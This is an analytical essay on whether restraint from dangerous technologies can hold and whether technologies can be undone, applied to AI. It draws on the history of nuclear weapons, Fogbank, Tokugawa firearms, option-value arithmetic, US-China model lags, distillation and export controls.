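| Human cloning | Good | Slow and small | Potentially many laboratories | Moderate | About 29 years so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Good for most couples | Slow; large for a few families | Many laboratories | Moderate | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Recombinant DNA | Poor | Fairly quick and large | A small scientific community | Easy among colleagues | About 7 months, then rules |
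| Nuclear power in Italy | Good | Slow and moderate | One government | Very easy | Since 1990 |
| Geoengineering | Partial | Fairly quick and huge, but shared | Large states | Easy at full scale | Since the 1970s |
| Covid challenge trials | Good, but slower | Quick and large, but shared | Drug companies | Easy | Until after the first vaccines |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Quick and overwhelming | One at first, later dozens | Fairly easy | Not at all for the first; decades for most states |
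| Biological weapons | Good for nuclear powers | Uncertain | Many states | Very hard | Since 1969 in the US; never in the USSR |
| Printing | Poor | Quick and large | Many workshops | Hard | Partial control only |
| Textile machinery | Poor | Quick and large | Several countries | Hard | About 20 years in the US |
| Strong encryption | Poor | Quick and moderate | Anyone with a computer | Nearly impossible | Under 10 years |
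| Mirror bacteria | Good | Slow and small | Nobody yet | Unknown | Since 2024, untested |

The pattern is broadly what Barnett and his co-founders would expect. Restraint lasted where the advantage was slow, small or shared with everyone else, or where people had a substitute. It failed, or never began, where somebody stood to gain a lot soon. Their rule leaves out detection, which also matters. Treaties covered both nuclear and biological weapons, but inspectors could look for enrichment plants, while a laboratory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines.

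However, these cases barely test the rule. Only nuclear weapons clearly offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, and no government tried to prevent the first bomb. The leading powers have not yet agreed in advance to stop a technology that each expected to be decisive. The rule could be true, but these cases would look the same if such an agreement were difficult but possible.

Even a perfect record would be short. Suppose someone begins with no opinion about how often restraint fails in such cases, and then sees it fail n times out of n. A standard formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it fails the next time at

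$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Counting nuclear weapons, printing, machinery and encryption as four fair tests gives an 83 percent chance that restraint fails. Counting nuclear weapons alone gives 67 percent. Either figure would make failure more likely than not, but neither is close to certainty.

### Limits of the method

Both sides picked their cases by outcome. AI Impacts and Maas searched for technologies that people had resisted, and Mechanize searched for resistance that had failed. Like the lists of multiple discoveries, these collections have no denominator, so they can't show how common restraint is. Restraint would be common if Maas's 160 candidates came from 500 valuable technologies that people could have built, but rare if they came from 50,000. A fairer study would take the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 called feasible and valuable, and find out what became of each.

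It is also hard to tell whether a technology was abandoned out of restraint or because it was a bad investment. Maas notes that cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and a government that cancels an expensive project may prefer to say it acted on principle. Conversely, people may assume that a technology nobody built was never viable, and so overlook a real decision to stop. Maas thinks scholars often make this mistake about weapons. Settling such cases would require a close reading of what the decision-makers wrote at the time, which most of the 160 cases have not had.

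The delay so far does not show that a technology will never arrive, either. There has been no credible report of a cloned person in the 29 years since the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep. If the chance had been 10 percent a year, the probability of waiting this long would have been only 5 percent, so the claim that human cloning would arrive early looks false. At 1 percent a year, the probability would have been 75 percent. The wait is therefore consistent both with people having given up human cloning for good and with its probable arrival this century.

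### Where AI falls in the comparison

AI has poor substitutes if Mechanize is right that only fully autonomous systems bring the full gain. However, people who want to restrain AI rarely propose giving up existing systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out what governments would need to halt development, would let people keep using them. Existing systems are a partial substitute for more advanced ones, and people could find new uses for them for years. How good a substitute they are depends on how much better the next systems would be, and the people who most fear those systems usually expect them to be far better.

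AI promises a large advantage and already delivers part of it, which makes restraint less likely. AI Impacts expects builders to capture more of the value of AI than they could of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas observes that some weapons states gave up would have taken many years to become useful, whereas AI earns money at every stage. Grace points out that nobody gains by building an AI that would ruin them, but this is a weaker reason for restraint if each model is only slightly riskier than the last and the last one made money.

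Few organisations can now build the most advanced AI, just as few countries could build nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but the number could grow quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. On that trend, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten, even if the chips did not improve. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient methods as well as hardware. The research restrictions would be closer to the Asilomar limits on genetic engineering than to nuclear inspections, but they would have to last for decades and bind people whose careers depend on the research.

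For the same reason, AI development is only partly detectable. Large data centres are easy to find, and *The Closing Window* proposes moving every big cluster of AI chips into monitored sites and tracking new chips from the factory. But inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear plant is unmistakable, while a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. AI is now harder to detect than uranium but easier than anthrax, and it will become harder to detect if the computation it needs keeps falling.

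There is little evidence of how long restraint on AI can last, since deliberate pauses have been recent and short. Progress has also stalled for other reasons. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", and Maas suggests that early investment in other methods may have delayed neural networks by decades. These episodes are evidence that funding choices have affected the timing of AI development, though nobody made those choices out of fear of the technology.

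How long and how completely restraint would need to hold depends on the danger. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough, because it would still leave nine builders. If the danger instead grows with the number of builders or how hastily they compete, the same ban would remove much of it.

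## Whether a technology can be undone once it exists

South Africa built nuclear weapons and then took them apart. Its engineers still knew how a bomb works, but the country would have needed time and money to make another. Whether this counts as undoing the technology depends on what must be removed: the knowledge of how to build it, the capacity to build it, or its effects on society.

People who say a technology cannot be undone usually mean that the knowledge behind it cannot be undone. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, quotes a group of American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone". But building a technology takes more than knowledge. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a would-be nuclear state also needs, among other things, enriched uranium or plutonium,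 processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to run a huge construction project.

People can also abandon a technology they still remember. An opinion article in Common Dreams gives the example of Project Orion, a plan from the early nuclear age for a rocket driven by a series of nuclear explosions. The idea is still in libraries, but nobody is building the rocket. This is a fair point, but few people ever wanted Orion, and the dispute about irreversibility is mainly over technologies that somebody still wants.

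### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged the comparison with fire. They argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and have not written down, and perhaps could not. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died, and nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". Later builders would have to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the old diagrams. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a break of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

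Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists began with a good theory of the bomb but badly underestimated the work needed to build one. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to cast plutonium, to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and to set off every part of an explosive shell at almost the same instant.

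MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer programs left out important physics, and they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and gave up. The designers had a motive to stress the importance of hands-on experience, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists.

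The spread of nuclear weapons is a third kind of evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviet team still needed four years to build a near copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan needed several years to master.

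These comparisons probably overstate the role of tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme that tested a bomb succeeded at the first attempt, which they admit counts against a strong version of their view.

### Why rebuilding is easier than building

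They raise the main objection to uninvention themselves. Anyone rebuilding a lost weapon knows that it can work, which the first builders did not. The Soviet Union ran only a modest research project until 1945, then made it a national priority after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked (and made the threat from the West more vivid). Later builders also know which approaches succeeded. The Americans pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time in case one failed, whereas the Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

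Some of the skill would also survive in related fields. Engineers at nuclear power plants know how to handle plutonium and predict how neutrons behave, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape a blast. A country that wanted only a crude bomb might need less skill than any programme so far has used, although MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that anyone had tried this. The history of the hydrogen bomb fits the objection well, since three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had.

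Iraq's nuclear weapons programme suggests that these advantages are limited. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb in 1991. Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to seek fissile material by a harder route, but inspectors also found that it lacked skilled people.

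Losing tacit knowledge would slow a rebuilding effort without preventing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the loss to friction. They think that in a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, the extra work might give others time to notice. This weakens the claim that the technology is irreversible, because people could lose the capacity to build a weapon and find it hard to recover. It does little to weaken the claim that the technology will eventually arrive, since a determined state could invent the weapon again.

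In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as all of these are dismantled. A government that melts down its warheads but keeps its laboratories, and still thinks of the bomb as the mark of a great power, has done little to make its disarmament hard to reverse.

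### Three cases

South Africa has gone further than any other state in giving up a bomb it built itself. Its weapons programme began around 1971 and had produced a weapon by about 1979, according to dates collected by MacKenzie and Spinardi. It built six bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War and white rule were both ending, destroyed design documents, and admitted all this in 1993. International inspectors then checked the account. But the country kept its highly enriched uranium, which is the hardest part to make, and its bombs had used the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. It could probably have rebuilt a bomb in less than the eight years it first took, though it has never tried, so nobody knows how much skill it lost. The case shows that a state can give up a working weapon of the kind that Barnett and colleagues call irresistible, at least when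 it feels less threatened.

The United States accidentally lost the technology for making Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. When the government began refurbishing the warhead in 2000, it had few records of how workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only the factory's pilot plant remained. Officials considered a substitute but dropped the idea because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. In March 2007, they discovered problems with the final batches from a new plant. An emergency effort failed to fix the problems in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late.

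GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready. The total was about 2 percent of what the government then expected the programme to cost, so the loss was embarrassing but inexpensive to repair for a country that was free to try.

Sources disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. GAO blamed management for opening the plant late and making too little use of the pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded from GAO's report that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that people had used the episode to argue for designing new warheads, and contends that the government only had to give Fogbank some priority. Both groups were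 arguing against new weapons, so they had reasons to play down the loss. But an article from Los Alamos, also in 2009, traced the problem to an impurity that was present in the raw material used in the 1980s but removed by modern cleaning. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful record-keepers would probably have left it out. This finding is better evidence of tacit knowledge than the delay itself.

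A similar loss may be under way among the designers. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, as saying that the remaining laboratory staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus" and that most could retire the next day.

Japan used to be the most famous case of a technology being undone. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese mastered firearms in the sixteenth century, then gave them up and returned to the sword for over 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

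Historians of Japan reject Perrin's argument. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that they found no basis for it in the archives. A decree of 1588 did order villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns, but officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked the warrior class. Villagers went on using guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. One lord counted 1,630 guns in villages across parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Enomoto says foreign historians have also refuted Perrin, including Howell (2009) in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*.

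Gun technology stood still in Japan because the country was at peace and had no rivals to give it a reason to improve its guns, much as Dafoe's theory of military competition would predict. But the knowledge, the guns and the habit of using them all survived, so the case doesn't support the hope that a technology can be reversed.

### Which parts of AI could be undone

A published AI model is harder to undo than a bomb design because the model file is the finished product. A state with a diagram of a bomb still has to learn how to build one. Someone who has a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine what it does, can run it on suitable hardware without knowing how it was trained. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore does not apply to copying a model, although it may apply to training a better one. Copies are exact and cost almost nothing to make, so a single surviving copy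 is enough to replace all the others.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model hard to withdraw. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority acted against the DeepSeek app within days, but people could still download the model, and within weeks the American company Perplexity had released a version retrained to answer questions that R1 had avoided for political reasons. Later that year, Google took its open-weight model Gemma off a website for developers after a US senator complained that the model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

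OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-4o, so it could remove the model from ChatGPT in a day, and did so in August 2025. The only obstacle was that some users had grown attached to the model. They protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

None of these was a serious attempt by governments to eliminate a model. Governments could probably make a model rare by forbidding websites to host it and cloud companies to run it, since the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips. But they could not confirm that every private copy had been deleted. The world will therefore keep at least the capabilities of the models whose weights have been published, for as long as people have computers to run them on.

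The capacity to train more advanced models is easier to lose because it depends on scarce chips, enormous data centres and skilled teams. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day period of training its largest Llama 3 model. Engineers probably learn to keep such a run going mostly by doing it. If frontier training stopped everywhere, the teams would break up and the chips would wear out or become obsolete within years.

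But later builders would have unusually large advantages with AI. They would have the published papers, the code and the old models, and they would know that the approach works. If efficiency research had continued in the meantime, they would also need far less equipment than the first builders did.

AI could also weaken the mechanism that makes uninvention possible. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skills into intelligent machines. Since then, models that learn from examples have learned many skills that nobody had written down as rules. If a model learned enough of the engineering to train its successors, the skill would no longer disappear when a team retired, and anyone with the model's weights and enough hardware would have much of what they needed to build those successors. The ability to build AI would then be almost as permanent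 as the knowledge behind it.

The social effects might last even if people gave up both. A company that replaced its translators with AI could switch the software off in an afternoon, but training new translators would take years if the old ones had left the profession. This is another example of Hughes's technological momentum, and it does not depend on whether anyone still has the weights.

### Irreversibility as a reason to wait

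If a decision cannot be undone, postponing it has a value that economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974 for the development of natural areas. People who cut down a forest now give up the choice of keeping it next year, when they will know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this choice reduces the net benefit of acting now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry independently published much the same result that year.

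An invented example shows how large the cost can be. Suppose that building a technology now gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. On average, building now is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

so it looks like a good bet. But suppose that waiting one period would reveal which outcome is coming, and that a gain one period later is worth only 90 percent as much. People would then build only if the news was good, and waiting would be worth

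$$0.7 \times (0.9 \times 10) + 0.3 \times 0 = 6.3$$

The delay costs 0.7 on average and avoids an expected loss of 6.

This result depends on the loss being irreversible. If people could reverse a bad outcome early enough to lose only 2 instead of 20, building now would be worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, slightly more than waiting. People who expect society to correct any problems with AI as they appear are in effect assuming a loss of about 2, and people who fear a permanent catastrophe are assuming one far above 20. With the original payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above about 5 percent, so a technological optimist can still have a reason to wait.

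The argument works only if people learn something by waiting. If they learned nothing, waiting would be worth only 0.9, because they would face the same gamble one period later. With these numbers, even a 2 percent chance of finding out the answer would make up for the delay. But some knowledge comes only from building. Reactors had to start producing plutonium before the scientists at Los Alamos learned, in 1944, that it would not work in a gun design. Similarly, a pause in AI would be worth more if people spent it studying existing systems, and less if the dangers appeared only in systems nobody had built yet.

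The other condition is that nobody else builds first. Suppose a rival might build during the wait, keep any gain for itself, and inflict the loss of 20 on everyone if things went badly. Waiting would then be worth −6 whenever the rival went ahead. If r is the chance that it does, the value of waiting is

$$6.3(1-r) - 6r = 6.3 - 12.3r$$

This is more than 1 when r is below about 43 percent. If everyone shared the gains from the rival's technology, waiting would be better than building at any r below 1, because the worst case would be the same gamble, worth 1, that was available at the start. Much of the case for hurrying therefore depends on how much of the benefit the winner could keep.

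Waiting also causes irreversible losses. If advanced AI would bring medical cures, as Barnett and colleagues expect, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. In the example, the reduction to 90 percent represents such losses. A reader who thinks it too small can use a larger one, but waiting remains the better choice until the delay destroys about 86 percent of the gain.

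Option value applies most clearly to the decision to publish a model's weights, because a company can delay publication but can't reverse it. A company should wait if it has serious doubts about a model's safety and expects to resolve them, even though outside researchers go without access in the meantime. But waiting achieves very little if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

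## What the AI industry shows about imitation, cost and supply

The value of waiting depends on how soon somebody else would build the same thing. Nobody can say how much later the telephone would have arrived without Bell and Gray. The records are better for AI, because several groups measure how capable each new model is, how much computation was used to train it, and how long rivals take to match it.

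### Whether modern AI came as soon as it could

Barnett and colleagues start their two-year wait for GPT-4 in 2020, but a sufficiently rich and determined buyer could have had the computing power a year or two earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020, performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so about 27,000 of them could have done the job in three months. About 65,000 of the older chips that Nvidia had sold since 2017 would also have been enough. At about $10,000 each, they would have cost $650 million, or around a fifth of the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business in 2019.

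But OpenAI used the methods of 2022. If better methods cut the computation required for a given model by two-thirds each year, which is one of the lower estimates, a team with the methods of 2020 would have needed nine times as much computation, or about 240,000 A100s. That is more than a third of everything Nvidia sold to data centres that year. So the wait was short in any case, from almost nothing to about four years, depending on whether methods count as a prerequisite.

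Imitation is quick partly because it repeats only the last step of decades of research. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network in 1958, and in 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train such networks. For most of the next 25 years funders and leading researchers preferred other approaches, while Geoffrey Hinton and a few colleagues kept working on neural networks with modest support. In 2012 Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network he had trained at home in about a week, on two graphics cards meant for video games.

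Krizhevsky's training run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, which the US government used to simulate nuclear weapons, could in principle have done that many in about a week. But no vision researcher could have got access to it, and nobody had yet collected the million labelled photographs that the network learned from. The photographs became available in 2009, about two years after Nvidia made its gaming chips easy to program for other purposes. Once the cheap chips and the photographs existed, neglect probably delayed progress by only two or three years. It may have caused a longer delay before then, because a well-funded field could have collected photographs and paid for suitable chips itself. Instead, AI researchers were lucky that people who wanted better-looking games paid for the chips.

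*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites an OpenAI estimate that from 2012 the computation used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Chips improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from people buying more of them and running them for longer. This would have been impossible if researchers had already been using all the computing power they could get. Early arrival therefore describes AI poorly before 2012 but well since about 2020, when several companies had come to believe that larger models would repay the cost.

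### How far behind the rivals are

Removing any one leading developer would now delay AI very little. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one number. OpenAI's best score rose about 8 points in the eight and a half months to April. At that rate, the 1.5-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four models equals about seven weeks of progress. However, all four companies are American, so a single US law could stop them all.

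A halt to AI development in the United States would still leave developers in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese contenders. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

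Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a related measure. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its testers found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, GLM-5.2 matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

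Other estimates vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its own. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives another, based on dozens of tests.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
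|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's evaluation | Tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
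| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten them at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, then tested its hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts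 to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which the strongest models did about 20 times.

The smallest published gaps are the least informative. The Next Web (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October. The Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On a scale of that kind, a lead of 39 points means winning a share of votes equal to

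$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Voters would prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. The ratio of the two scores doesn't show how many months apart the models are, because the scale has no natural zero.

Developers can also tune a model to score highly on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could arise because people who run private tests may use an outside host that serves a degraded version of the model. If the correction is roughly right, a four-month gap on public tests is really seven or eight months, close to CAISI's estimate.

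### Why a short lag may only show copying

A team that finishes four months after seeing a rival's product might have taken much longer without the rival, so none of these lags measures how long the followers would have taken alone.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close behind. He doubts that they discover better methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Followers gain more from reconstructing what the leaders have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem before answering, had several imitators within months. Followers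 succeeded partly because they knew the thing could be done, as the Soviets did when they built their bomb.

The lag has varied with how much there was to copy. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after the preview of o1, although it did not fully catch up.

Followers also train their models on answers collected from the leaders' stronger models, a practice loosely called distillation. Ho estimates that this can cut the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), a surprisingly small amount, are enough to pass on much of R1's skill, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*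 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check either account.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate of distillation's total effect by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. America has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which would give it a 13-month lead if nobody distilled. Distillation removes about half of that lead. The estimate is second-hand and depends on a model, so the exact number of months deserves little weight.

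An American halt would delay AI by more than the seven months by which Chinese developers lag. They might well reach the level at which the Americans had stopped in about that time, but they would then have nobody ahead of them to copy. They would have to work out each further step themselves, with a sixteenth of the computing power. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He is probably right that they would eventually, but they would advance more slowly than they do now.

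Copying is therefore weak evidence that advanced AI would arrive early even under a ban, because a ban that stopped the leaders would also take away what the followers copy.

### Chips, data centres and money

Few companies can make the equipment that advanced AI needs. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments acting together could therefore cut off most of the supply of new chips. Nobody had that much control over encryption software, which anyone with a computer could write. But a cut-off would not remove the chips already in use, which last for years, and China makes some less advanced chips itself.

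Ho expects the leading companies to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, according to the Financial Times. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for those four companies and Oracle, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

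Costs like these make AI stoppable in principle, since progress depends on a few firms that need permits, electricity and willing investors. They also make it harder to stop in practice, because chip makers, builders, lenders and local governments come to depend on the spending. Hughes described the same momentum in electric power. Stopping only the training of more advanced models would meet less resistance than a broader limit, because much of the equipment serves existing customers and could go on doing so.

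### What US export controls did

In October 2022, the United States began one form of supply restriction by barring the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. It has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

People who think the controls failed have their best evidence in the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In April 2026, Ho guessed that the gaps in computing power and capability had not changed much over time. Scarcity may even have pushed Chinese developers to take risks on more efficient designs.

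But Chinese developers are clearly short of chips. MiniMax and Z.AI together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic did in 2025, and Z.AI's chief executive has said that the gap with America may be widening. American export controls also had large holes. Chinese companies smuggled chips or rented them in data centres abroad, so their success is partly due to American hardware. 80,000 Hours concludes that China could not keep up as well as it does without American help.

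The US government moved to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. It has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says matches models three or four times as large. This claim is untested, but efficiency gains of this kind make limits on hardware less effective.

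Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow from three to six months to nine months. On one widely used index that November, Anthropic's leading model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, although the index had just changed its methods in ways that hurt the Chinese models. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and evasion of export controls, though it would profit from both measures.

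The effect of the controls is the difference between the present gap and the gap there would have been if China had bought freely. Nobody has observed the second gap, so even an exact measurement of the present lag would not show what the controls achieved. They seem to have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years so far, though the effect could grow now that the rental route is closing. They were also easier to evade than a joint halt would be, because the country that imposed them kept advancing and its rivals could learn from everything it released.

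### How fast a limit on computation would wear away

A joint halt would probably rest on a limit on computation, and better methods would gradually weaken it. Suppose governments cap the computation in any training run, and a dangerous capability needs 100 times the cap. If the computation required falls by a factor g each year, the capability comes within reach after

$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

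years. Estimates of g differ enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several, including two by Ho and colleagues from 2024 and 2025. The highest come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. For each level of capability, its author plotted the cheapest model to reach that level against time, and then combined the slopes.

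| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Years until the capability is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024; models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025; main estimate | 2.6 |
| 10× | Epoch AI; best guess for all training | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI; median across capability levels, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 |
| 60× | MIRI; weighted average across capability levels | 1.1 |

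All these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×, and MIRI's author expects about 20× over the next year, with a range of 2× to 200×. But progress has clearly been fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with little more than a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4, and the newer model scored 22 points higher on the capabilities index.

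The higher rates are probably the wrong ones to use for a capability that nobody has built yet. They measure how cheaply followers reach a level that somebody else has already reached, often with the help of distillation, and they exclude the cost of training the stronger model. Distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't create new ones. If every developer obeyed the cap, there would be no stronger model to learn from. The higher rates would be more relevant if somebody had built one before the cap took effect, or built one secretly.

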